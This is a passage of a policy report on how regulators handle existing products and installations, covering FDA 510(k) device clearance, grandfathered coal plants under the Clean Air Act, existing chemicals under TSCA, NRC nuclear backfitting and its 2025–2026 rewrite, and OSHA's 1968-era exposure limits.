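Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, defend the pathway as a deliberate effort to regulate sensibly without the staff for full reviews or the performance standards that Congress had envisioned. Some evidence supports them. The FDA came to ask for performance data, and sometimes clinical data, when a technical change might affect safety, and the 1990 act confirmed its power to do so. The act also gave the FDA "special controls" for Class II devices, such as patient registries and monitoring after sale, which were easier to impose than formal performance standards. It also ended a rule that let a device go on sale if the FDA failed to respond within 90 days.

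The 1990 act tightened some requirements while making the weak test permanent. In 1997 Congress loosened requirements by exempting most Class I devices from premarket notification and telling the FDA to ask for no more than the "least burdensome" evidence of equivalence when a device used new technology. The exemption was sensibly intended to free reviewers for riskier devices, but the limit on evidence weakened the requirements for the devices that most needed scrutiny.

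Requirements tightened most clearly for surgical mesh, a screen that surgeons implant to reinforce weak tissue. In 2010, Kessler and Phillips used mesh to illustrate how the system worked. Three expert panels had put it in Class II on the understanding that it would have to meet performance standards. The FDA did not make those standards a priority, and over 34 years it cleared 547 mesh submissions, some for products made of new absorbable materials.

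Mesh injured many women when surgeons inserted it through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop out of place. The FDA warned about complications in 2008 and said in 2011 that serious ones were not rare. In January 2016 it moved mesh for this use into Class III, and in April 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough. The tightened requirements removed a product that would have stayed on the market under the old rule. However, the removal came eleven years after the first warning and applied to only one use of mesh, while hernia mesh stayed in Class II.

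Metal-on-metal hips followed a similar course. In May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study the hips already in patients (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012), and in 2016 it required premarket approval for total hip replacements of this kind. A 2012 change in procedure helped by letting the agency make such decisions by administrative order, which takes fewer steps than a full regulation. But in both cases the FDA raised the requirement for a single type of device, after those devices had hurt people, and did not change the equivalence test.

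### Why nobody replaced the pathway

The FDA rejected the Institute's main recommendation as soon as the report came out in July 2011. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said the agency did not believe it should eliminate 510(k), though it was open to improvements. The recommendation was easier to reject because the Institute offered no replacement, saying that the available information was inadequate for designing one. Congress would have had to give up a system that thousands of companies knew how to use, with only a research programme to take its place.

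Money was also a problem. The Institute was not proposing premarket approval for every device, but even a middle course would have needed many more reviewers. At the 1987 figure of 1,200 hours per review, fully reviewing all 3,238 devices cleared in 2025 would take about 1,900 full-time reviewers. The FDA's entire device centre had 2,260 employees in 2024, according to its *CDRH Annual Report 2024*.

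Since 2002 companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, which has tied the FDA more closely to the existing system. In return, the FDA has to meet targets, such as deciding 90 percent of 510(k) notices within 90 days, and a slower, more demanding review would make those targets harder to meet. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the Institute of Medicine found that the FDA had diverted money from other work to keep it going. When the Institute wrote its report, the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing devices and not on monitoring them after sale, so the fees did not pay for the safety data that a replacement for the 510(k) pathway would have required.

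Manufacturers also fought smaller changes. When the FDA proposed restricting split predicates, industry groups warned that this would discourage innovation, and in January 2011 the agency said it would instead issue guidance on using several predicates. In July 2011 it published draft guidance on when a manufacturer that alters an existing device must file a new notice. Companies largely decide this for themselves, so a device can gradually come to differ from the version the FDA cleared. In 2012, after what O'Reilly describes as heavy lobbying, Congress ordered the FDA to withdraw the draft. That year Shuren and patient advocates also asked Congress to let the FDA refuse predicates that manufacturers had recalled voluntarily, but Congress passed a weaker measure.

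Reform since then has mostly relied on persuasion. In 2018 the FDA said it wanted to steer manufacturers towards predicates less than ten years old, although the later *JAMA* finding on older predicates casts doubt on whether this would help. In 2023 its draft guidance encouraged manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls. Such guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can still cite a recalled device if the law allows it. The FDA's current performance goals under the fee programme run through fiscal year 2027, so the next renewal is an obvious opportunity for Congress to change the statute.

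Recent research has focused more on what happens after a device goes on sale. The study that Craven describes calls for closer monitoring of high-risk devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls of AI-enabled devices came mostly soon after clearance and mainly involved products that had not been clinically validated. It suggests making clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. If a device with an expired clearance also stopped being a valid predicate, weak devices would gradually drop out of the pool of predicates, and the baseline could rise without the FDA having to prove a case against each one.

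## Exempting existing installations from new rules

The 1976 device law let products already on sale stay on the market. Many other laws also exempt existing products or installations from new requirements, a practice called grandfathering. Owners of old buildings often don't have to add the sprinklers that new buildings need, and older standards have also carried over to nuclear plants, the Boeing 737 MAX and AI models released before a certain date. The best-studied case is American coal power. Since the 1970s, federal law has set much stricter requirements for new coal plants than for old ones, and many of the old ones have run much longer than Congress expected.

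### Why lawmakers exempt old plants, and what can go wrong

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) gives three reasons why lawmakers like these exemptions. Pollution controls usually cost less to build into a new plant than to add to an old one. It also seems unfair to change the rules on people who invested under the old ones. The third reason is political: existing firms have workers and lobbyists, unlike firms that don't exist yet. This reason is probably the strongest, because a law that covered every plant might never pass, and a law that covers only new plants will eventually cover all of them if the old ones close on schedule.

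Exempting existing installations from a new rule gives their owners a reason to keep them running. Suppose an old plant costs $80 million a year to run, and the cost rises by $2 million each year as it wears out. A new plant would cost $100 million a year, including the cost of building it, so the owner replaces the old one after 10 years. If a rule adds $20 million a year to the cost of the new plant only, the owner waits 20 years instead.

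Suppose also that the old plant emits 50,000 tons of pollution a year, a new plant without the rule 20,000, and a new plant under the rule 5,000. Over the first 20 years, total emissions are 700,000 tons without the rule and 1,000,000 with it. After that, the rule cuts emissions by 15,000 tons a year, so it takes until year 40 to make up the difference. Stavins calls such increases short-term, but warns that they last a very long time for power plants and buildings, which wear out slowly.

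### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

Sulfur dioxide harms the lungs and causes acid rain. The 1970 Clean Air Act limited how much of it large new boilers could emit per unit of heat, but left existing boilers to the states. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process for new and modified plants. Large new power-plant boilers now had to remove up to 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide, which in practice required a scrubber, a device that takes sulfur out of the exhaust gas. The EPA later estimated that installing a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million.

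The rule became much stricter, but only for boilers not yet built. Lawmakers thought this would be enough because they expected plants to last about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then more than twenty years old would close within 5 to 20 years (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, *Still your grandfather's boiler*, 2022). But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call the exemption the law's tragic flaw (*The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, The Regulatory Review, 2016).

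Congress had provided that a plant would lose its exemption if it made a "major modification" that increased its emissions. But in 1975 the EPA had excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement from the definition of a modification, and by the early 1980s engineers could refurbish an old plant well enough to keep it in regular service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*. Owners could then call the refurbishment routine. By the late 1980s, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Duke would normally have scrapped them, but from 1988 to 2000 it replaced boiler parts instead, at several times the original cost of the generating units.

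The first big test came in 1988, when Wisconsin Electric proposed replacing worn steam drums and air heaters at five old units. The company considered the work routine, but the EPA decided that it would extend the plant's life and so needed a permit (the Heritage Foundation's *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform* gives a critic's account). A federal appeals court largely sided with the EPA in 1990.

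In November 1999 the government sued seven utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over projects going back 15 to 20 years. The utilities said they were stunned that the EPA now counted such work as major modification. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes a case that the industry found especially galling, in which Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a more fuel-efficient design. An EPA official ruled that this would trigger a review, and the company had to promise not to run the plant harder than before.

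In 2003 the EPA, under a new administration, issued a rule that treated replacement work as routine, and therefore exempt, if it cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's value in a year. Even the Cato Institute's *New Source Review*, which opposed the old rules, called this definition dubious, since an owner could rebuild the whole plant in five years and stay exempt. A federal appeals court blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected Duke's argument that a project counted as a modification only if it raised the plant's hourly rate of emissions, so running a refurbished plant for more hours could also count.

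Recent changes have mostly favoured old plants. In September 2025 the EPA dropped a policy under which restarting a long-idle plant could require a new-source permit, according to the National Law Review's *Permitting Reform Ahead* (2025). In July 2026 an appeals court upheld a rule on measuring a project's emissions but left room for lawsuits over individual projects, according to Guillén's *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (2026). The rule lets owners subtract decreases from increases at the first step of the test for whether a project needs review. An owner whose project adds 60 tons of sulfur dioxide a year at one boiler and removes 30 at another can count the increase as 30 tons, which is below the 40-ton threshold for review.

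In September 2026 the agency also repealed most of its 2024 carbon rules, including those for existing coal plants. One reason it gave was that the rules would have made many power plants retire prematurely (EPA, 2026). Many American coal plants were by then well past the 30 years Congress had expected them to last.

### What the exemption did

In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) compared exempt coal boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review. According to the 2022 draft of their study, they separated the effect of the exemption from other differences by controlling for age, size, state sulfur limits and the price of pollution permits, and by using differences in when the federal rules reached boilers of different sizes and uses.

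The exemption lowered a boiler's estimated chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a drop from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. If those rates held for 20 years, 72 percent of exempt boilers would remain in service, compared with 44 percent without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours (48 days) a year.

The study estimates that the extra sulfur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. The draft had put the damage at up to $65 billion, though its estimates for retirement and running time were smaller than the published ones. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size, especially in dollars. Revesz, a longtime critic of the exemption, co-wrote the study.

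Bushnell and Wolfram studied what happened when the government started to enforce the modification trigger. Their control group was plants that already had scrubbers, which had little to lose from a review. In their 2006 draft, plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1 percent relative to the control group between 1998 and 2002, although several other versions of the analysis showed no statistically clear effect. The draft found no loss of fuel efficiency and could rule out a loss of even 1 percent, so the industry's warning that enforcement would make plants less efficient looks exaggerated. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), also found lower investment and no discernible effect on emissions.

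Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, modelled the decisions of boiler owners. Each year the owner can keep a boiler or replace it, add a scrubber, or switch to cleaner coal. Replacing the boiler ends its exemption. Heutel fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, when roughly 85 percent were exempt from the 1970 standards. He then simulated what would have happened if the policy had changed in 1985.

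| Simulated change in 1985 | Sulfur dioxide emissions in 1995, compared with actual policy |
|---|---|
| End the exemption | about 60% lower |
| End the exemption, but owners can replace coal boilers only with coal boilers | about 55% lower |
| End the exemption, with the rule modelled as a charge on total emissions | about 5% lower |
| Make the standard for new boilers 10% stricter | 10% lower |
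| Make the standard for new boilers 10% weaker | 4% higher |

A stricter standard discouraged replacement, as the theory predicts, but emissions still fell. The new boilers that owners chose not to build would have burned coal, and a new coal boiler is not always much cleaner than an old one. The invented example above has a different result because its replacement plant is far cleaner than the old one.

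The 5 percent result shows that the model's estimates depend heavily on how it represents the law. If the rule applied to total emissions, owners could comply by running old boilers less instead of replacing them. Heutel considers this version less realistic because the actual standards limited emissions per unit of heat.

These studies disagree partly because they address different questions. Heutel found that a slightly stricter standard for new boilers would not have raised emissions, and Bushnell and Wolfram found that stricter enforcement at old plants did not raise them either. Neither result means the exemption was harmless, and in Heutel's main model, ending it would have cut emissions by more than half.

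The two studies do conflict over retirement. Bushnell and Wolfram found that existing plants were more likely to close in counties with poor air quality, where new plants faced the strictest rules, than elsewhere. If the exemption were keeping existing plants open, one would expect the opposite. The pattern was weaker in states where many other counties also had poor air, perhaps because a replacement nearby would have been expensive too. Bushnell and Wolfram described this evidence as inconclusive and their measure of regional air quality as crude. The 2025 study deserves more weight because it compares exempt and non-exempt boilers directly and accounts for state sulfur rules.

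### Chemicals already in use

An exemption for an existing chemical can last indefinitely, because a chemical formula doesn't wear out as a boiler does. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but it left roughly 62,000 existing chemicals in use without a safety review. The EPA could order tests on an existing chemical only after showing that it might be dangerous or that people had substantial exposure to it, which was hard to do without test data.

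To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, weigh the costs, and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would deal with the risk. This was a heavy burden of revision (what a regulator must prove before it can change a rule). In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, already a known carcinogen. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The EPA did not use this power to ban another existing chemical for the next 25 years.

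Congress amended the law in 2016 to remove the "least burdensome" test. The EPA now had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable without considering costs, but could still weigh them when choosing a restriction. The amendment also made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and required the agency to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019, with deadlines for finishing them. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only type still imported into the United States.

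The exemption for existing chemicals will still last a long time in practice. About 40,000 chemicals were in active use, according to a count made after the amendments. If the EPA finished 20 evaluations every three years, it would need 6,000 years to evaluate them all, or 300 years if only one in twenty needed a full evaluation.

### How to make an exemption temporary

The simplest way to limit an exemption is to set an expiry date. If Congress had exempted existing coal boilers for 30 years in 1977, owners would have had the full working life that lawmakers expected, and the exemption would have ended in 2007. The 2024 asbestos ban gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert. An expiry date answers most of the fairness argument, and Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that fairness cannot justify exemptions without significant limits.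 Owners can lobby for an extension as the date approaches, but the exemption ends unless they get one.

A trigger can also work if owners can't easily avoid it. Lawyers argued for decades over what "routine" meant. The 20 percent rule was clearer, but it counted spending afresh each year, and a limit on total spending since 1977 would have been harder to avoid. Any trigger based on investment will still discourage some useful improvements, as it did in Detroit.

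The third option is to charge old and new plants the same price for the harm they do. In 1990 Congress created a market in permits for sulfur dioxide, which covered the dirtiest coal units from 1995 and most of the rest from 2000. Ellerman and Dubroeucq's *The Sources of Emission Reductions* examined nearly 2,000 generating units from 1985 to 2002 and found that cleaning up old plants contributed by far the most to the fall in emissions.

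Owners of existing plants received free permits and kept receiving them after a plant closed, so this compensation gave them no reason to keep an old plant running. However, the permit market did not remove the extra requirements on new plants, and Bialek-Gregory and colleagues found that the exemption still had strong effects long after later policies were introduced. The permit price also has to stay high enough to affect owners' decisions. Under a successor programme that began in 2015, the emission limits were so lenient that permits sold for about $1 to $5.

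## Imposing new requirements on operating nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order changes to a reactor it has already licensed, which is called backfitting, whereas the Clean Air Act mostly left old coal plants alone. Unless an exception applies, the NRC must first show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and be worth the cost. The power to backfit matters because reactors last so long. Most American reactors are already running past 40 years on renewed licences, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

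### How the backfit rule works

The backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109) requires NRC staff who want a change at an operating plant to answer four questions.

1. Is it a backfit? It is if the owner would have to alter the plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation because of a new regulation, or because the staff now interpret an old regulation differently. Requests for information don't count, and neither do changes that the owner is free to decline.
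2. Does the plant need the change to comply with its licence or with existing rules? If so, the NRC can order it without showing that the benefits justify the cost.
3. Is the change necessary for "adequate protection" of the public? If so, the NRC must order it whatever it costs. The same applies if the Commission, the five members who head the agency, redefines what level of protection is adequate. Cost can only affect the choice between methods that would each provide that protection.
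4. If neither exception applies, would the change substantially increase protection, and would the increase justify the cost? The NRC can order the change only if the answer to both is yes.

The NRC does not define adequate protection with a number. It presumes that a plant that meets the existing rules provides adequate protection, so most proposals to improve on those rules have to pass the cost-benefit test.

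The compliance exception does not cover every case in which NRC staff conclude that a plant breaks existing rules. In 2015 the staff told the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois that its analysis of certain safety valves, which the NRC had approved years earlier, broke existing rules. The company appealed, and in 2016 the agency's top staff official sided with it because the staff had changed their view of the standard and had not found a mistake in the original approval. A regulator that has accepted an argument may therefore have to meet the full cost-benefit test before it can require a better one.

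### From 1970 to 1988

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted the first backfit rule in 1970. It allowed the agency to require a backfit if it found that the change would provide substantial additional protection required for public safety. The agency seldom made this finding formally and imposed many changes through staff guidance instead. Plant owners complained of many demands that nobody had ranked or estimated the cost of, and in 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule with a cost-benefit test.

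The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the 1985 rule, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck it down because it was unclear about when the NRC could consider cost. The court held that the Atomic Energy Act forbids the agency to consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but lets it consider cost for anything beyond that. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with explicit exceptions, and the same court upheld it in 1989. The NRC can therefore still raise the baseline without a cost-benefit test, but only by deciding that adequate protection now requires more than it used to.

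### A cost-benefit example

The NRC measures the health benefit of a backfit in person-rem, the sum of the radiation doses to everyone exposed. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans. In guidance revised in 2022, the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. It got this figure by multiplying a $9 million value for a statistical life by the estimated harm from one rem, equivalent to a 0.058 percent chance of death.

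Suppose a reactor with 20 years left to run has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that releases a large amount of radiation. The accident would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem and cause $10 billion of other damage. A new safety system would halve the chance of the accident, which the NRC accepts as a substantial increase in protection. The system costs $15 million, roughly what NRC staff estimated in 2012 for one of the filtered vents discussed below.

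The accident's total cost is 5 million × $5,200 + $10 billion, or $36 billion. Reducing its yearly probability by 5 in a million is worth $180,000 a year, or $3.6 million over 20 years. The system fails the test by a wide margin, even before discounting, which gives later benefits less weight.

The table shows what happens if the accident is ten times as likely, or if the other damage is $190 billion, about what Japan's government estimated in 2016 for the Fukushima accident.

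| Assumption | Benefit, no discounting | Discounted at 3% a year | Discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $3.6 million | $2.7 million | $1.9 million |
| Accident ten times as likely | $36 million | $26.8 million | $19.1 million |
| Damage on the scale of Fukushima | $21.6 million | $16.1 million | $11.4 million |

The $15 million system passes at either discount rate if the higher accident rate is used. With Fukushima-scale damage, it passes at 3 percent but fails at 7 percent. Whether it passes therefore depends on quantities that nobody knows well. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. Engineers usually calculate a much lower rate for American plants. They may be right, since the wrecked reactors differed from today's American ones and owners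 made changes after each accident, but a tenfold error is hard to rule out.

The NRC also valued each person-rem of avoided radiation exposure at $1,000 from the mid-1970s until 1995 and then at $2,000 until the 2022 revision, although it sometimes tested higher values. Prices nearly doubled between 1995 and 2022, so the same health benefit justified less and less real spending on safety, without any change to the backfit rule.

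### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

The NRC imposed its largest waves of backfits before the 1985 rule. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the foam around some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, including many that served safety systems. In 1980 the NRC issued fire rules, including several that older plants also had to meet. Owners had to protect at least one set of the cables needed to shut down the reactor, for example with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours.

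Putting the 1980 fire rules into practice took much longer than writing them. The NRC granted hundreds of exemptions, and tests in the early 1990s showed that Thermo-Lag, a material that many plants used for their fire barriers, failed before its rated time. Owners then had to replace or reinforce barriers they had installed to comply with the rules.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to more than a hundred new requirements. Owners had to improve control-room instruments, retrain operators and put an engineer on each shift to advise them. They also had to work with local governments on emergency plans. The NRC imposed most of these requirements without formally testing whether each was worth its cost, and the industry's reaction helped produce the 1985 rule.

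Some backfitting continued under the stricter test. In 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to withstand a station blackout, the loss of all its alternating-current power, for a set time, typically four or eight hours. It estimated that the rule would cost the industry $60 million and avoid 145,000 person-rem of radiation exposure. This came to about $410 per person-rem, well under the $1,000 at which the NRC then valued each person-rem avoided. The rule tightened requirements, but the blackout at Fukushima lasted for days, far longer than the rule typically required plants to withstand.

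### After Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A year later the NRC issued three orders to American plants. Owners had to:

- obtain portable pumps and generators and plan how to use them in a long blackout
- install reliable vents on boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima, so that operators could relieve the pressure
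- install better water-level gauges in the pools that hold spent fuel.

The Commission justified the orders on portable equipment and vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. It exempted itself from the backfit rule to order the gauges. A determined Commission can evidently avoid the cost-benefit test quickly, at least in the year after a disaster.

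The process slowed when the staff proposed filters for the vents. Opening a vent can save the containment but also releases radioactive gas, and a filter would catch much of the radioactive material. In 2012 the staff recommended filtered vents for 31 reactors. The benefits they could put in dollars fell short of the cost, so they also cited benefits that are hard to price, such as an extra layer of protection when accident estimates are uncertain. In 2013 the Commission instead ordered vents that would work during a meltdown and told the staff to study filters further, but it dropped the filter proposal in 2015.

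Sweden, France and Germany had fitted filtered vents to their reactors by the early 1990s, so neither cost nor technology ruled them out. The Commission's decision not to require them was still defensible. Later staff analysis suggested that pumping water into the containment could trap much of the radioactive material at lower cost, and the 2013 order came to include such measures. But as the invented example shows, a different accident estimate could have reversed the result of the test that the filters failed.

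The narrowing of the permanent rule is harder to defend. After Fukushima, the NRC told owners to recalculate the floods and earthquakes that could strike their sites, and for many plants the results were worse than the original design had assumed. The staff's draft rule would have required emergency equipment to withstand the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the Commission voted 3 to 2 to remove that requirement and deal with such hazards plant by plant. The final rule wrote the main 2012 orders into regulation, so that tightening survived. But it did not give owners a general duty to prepare for hazards worse than the original estimates. This is close to entrenchment because the NRC itself had asked for the evidence that those estimates were too low, although some owners had already made changes in response to it.

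### Periodic safety review in Europe

European regulators require operators to compare each reactor with current standards roughly every ten years and propose improvements, a process called a periodic safety review. American licence renewal instead concentrates on whether ageing parts will remain sound, and otherwise largely keeps the plant's existing requirements.

The European Union wrote this approach into law with a 2014 amendment to its Euratom directive on nuclear safety. New reactors must be designed and operated with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happens, avoiding large releases and early releases that leave no time for emergency measures. For reactors that already had a construction licence, the same objective guides "reasonably practicable" improvements, including those that operators identify in their ten-year reviews. Old plants therefore don't have to match new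 ones, and cost still matters. But the operator has to explain why its plant falls short of the objective, whereas in the United States the regulator has to justify requiring an upgrade.

New requirements can bring old reactors closer to the safety of modern ones, as they have in France. The oldest reactors France still runs are its 32 reactors of 900 megawatts, most of which started up between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. For their fourth review, the French regulator asked the state-owned operator, EDF, to bring their safety as close as it reasonably could to that of the EPR, a reactor designed decades later. In February 2021, the regulator set the conditions for running them beyond 40 years. EDF has to add a system that would spread and cool a molten core under the reactor vessel, to keep it from melting through the concrete base. EDF also has to improve the cooling of spent fuel and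 protect emergency equipment against extreme earthquakes and floods.

The American cost-benefit test would probably have rejected some of these changes. France also has advantages that don't come from its law. One owner can design a modification once and install it in 32 similar reactors, while American reactors have many owners and designs. The French process is also slow. The oldest of the reactors had passed 40 years by the time the regulator set its conditions, and the regulator let EDF finish some of the work several years after each review. Severe accidents are too rare for accident records to show how much safer the changes have made French plants.

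### Whether backfitting made plants too expensive

The main objection to backfitting is that it made nuclear plants too expensive and their costs unpredictable. Komanoff (1981), in *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, found that the real cost of building an American nuclear plant rose by 142 percent between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68 percent for coal plants. He attributed much of the nuclear increase to expanding safety requirements. Changes are especially costly during construction, because workers may have to tear out what they have just built while interest accumulates. If a utility has borrowed $3 billion at 10 percent, a one-year delay adds $300 million in interest to the cost of the changes themselves.

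However, regulation explains only part of the cost. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, partly because of safety rules and partly because productivity on building sites fell. The licence for the two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, protected their approved design against most later NRC demands, but the reactors still cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, and were finished seven years late.

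The industry has a reasonable complaint about Vogtle, though it concerns the builder's own changes more than new demands from the regulator. The owner needed NRC approval to alter some design details fixed in the licence, and the agency now thinks some of those details may not have mattered to safety, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The cost objection is weaker for plants already in operation. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, with the fire and Three Mile Island requirements in place. Much of the improvement came from better management, but the new requirements evidently didn't prevent reliable operation. New requirements are unpredictable partly because regulators wait for accidents before imposing them. An advantage of the European system is that owners know a review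 is due every ten years and can budget for it.

### The 2025–2026 rewrite

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The agency had until 23 November 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC news*. Two of the resulting proposals directly concern backfitting.

In July 2026 the NRC published the larger proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The order had called for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC could demand design changes once construction was under way. Current rules allow a certified design to be changed if this would make plants more standardised, and the proposal would remove that ground. POWER reports that the aim is to raise the threshold for changes during construction. The effect would be modest, since the NRC could still order changes for safety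 reasons.

The other proposal, from September, would update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The backfit rule governs those requirements, so this proposal could matter more for operating plants than the July one.

The proposals would also remove several occasions for looking at an old approval again:

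| Approval | Current limit | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed operating licence | 20 years | 40 years |
| Licence to manufacture reactors | 15 years | 40 years |
| Early approval of a site | 20 years | No expiry, though some findings would need updating after 20 years |
| Standard design approval | Expires | No expiry |

French operators have to compare their plants with modern standards every ten years, while an American owner could go 40 years between renewals. The NRC can act between renewals, but it would usually have to satisfy the backfit rule first.

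Loosening a requirement is easier than tightening one. A change that is optional for plant owners is not a backfit, so the NRC doesn't have to show that it would substantially increase protection. Much of the July proposal consists of such options. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that "the name of the game right now is optionality", according to POWER. The agency estimates that the proposal would save it and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million discounted at 7 percent. Some of the old requirements may well be wasteful, but the backfit rule favors loosening either way, because it puts a heavy burden of proof on tightening and none on optional relief.

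A separate NRC proposal from July could make the cost-benefit test harder to pass. It would drop the principle that plants should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, which assumes that even tiny doses carry some risk. The person-rem calculation rests on the same assumption. If the NRC also stopped counting very small doses in that calculation, the estimated benefit of many backfits would shrink, because much of the total dose from a large accident comes from small doses to many people.

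Neither of the two main proposals was final by late October 2026. In February the NRC planned to publish both final rules on 23 November (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). By July Nieh expected the Commission to consider the larger one around the end of the year or early in 2027. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order. That measure lets applicants for commercial licences use test data and analyses from reactors that the Energy or War departments have authorised.

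The NRC has also finalised smaller changes. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, it made its mandatory licensing hearings more flexible from May 2026 and adopted a conditional expiry date for the rule requiring new reactor designs to be assessed for the impact of a large aircraft. In November it announced a rule that would focus its independent safety committee on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

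The most important decision so far for operating plants may be about inspections. Morgan Lewis reports that the Commission approved cuts of about 38 percent in the resources for routine safety inspections and 50 percent for security inspections. Fewer inspections weaken the NRC's long-standing argument that American plants don't need periodic safety reviews because the agency supervises them continuously. Inspectors also find many of the faults that allow the agency to use the compliance exception, so the cuts could reduce backfitting even if the backfit rule doesn't change.

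## Workplace exposure limits that stayed at their 1968 values

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, has no equivalent of the NRC's adequate-protection exception that would let it avoid its burden of proof. Most of its limits on chemicals in workplace air come from a list that a private body published in 1968. OSHA has said for decades that many of these limits are too weak, but it has managed to replace only a few.

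### How the limits became law

A permissible exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance that an employer may let workers breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) two years to adopt existing federal and consensus standards without public comment or hearings. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 425 limits this way, about 400 of them from the 1968 list of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private organisation of specialists from government agencies and universities. The Labor Department already applied that list to government contractors.

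This was a sensible way to start because it gave workers some protection at once. Congress did not expect the limits to last. A Senate report called it essential that such standards "be constantly improved and replaced" as knowledge grew. ACGIH updates its own list every year, but OSHA has left most of its limits unchanged, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). These limits largely reflect a chemical's immediate effects and take little account of newer research on illness from long exposure at lower levels.

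Since the two-year window closed, OSHA has had to show four things before it can lower a limit:

- Workers face a significant risk of material harm under the present limit.
- The new limit would substantially reduce that risk.
- Employers can meet it with technology that exists or that they can reasonably develop.
- The cost would not threaten the industry's long-term profitability or competitive structure.

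OSHA must also hold a hearing if anyone asks for one, and support its findings with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most agencies' rules. It adopted the 1971 limits without having to meet any of these requirements.

### The Benzene ruling

The first of the four requirements comes from a case about benzene, a chemical in petrol and many solvents. In 1971 OSHA adopted a consensus limit of 10 parts per million (ppm). By 1976 its research arm considered it conclusively shown that benzene causes leukaemia, although the known cases involved high exposures. In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit to 1 ppm, because its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest feasible limit.

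In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, though no opinion won a majority on every point. The lead opinion held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA had to find a significant risk at 10 ppm before lowering the limit. OSHA had not asked for comments on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. Nobody had shown that 10 ppm was safe either, but the ruling left that limit in force.

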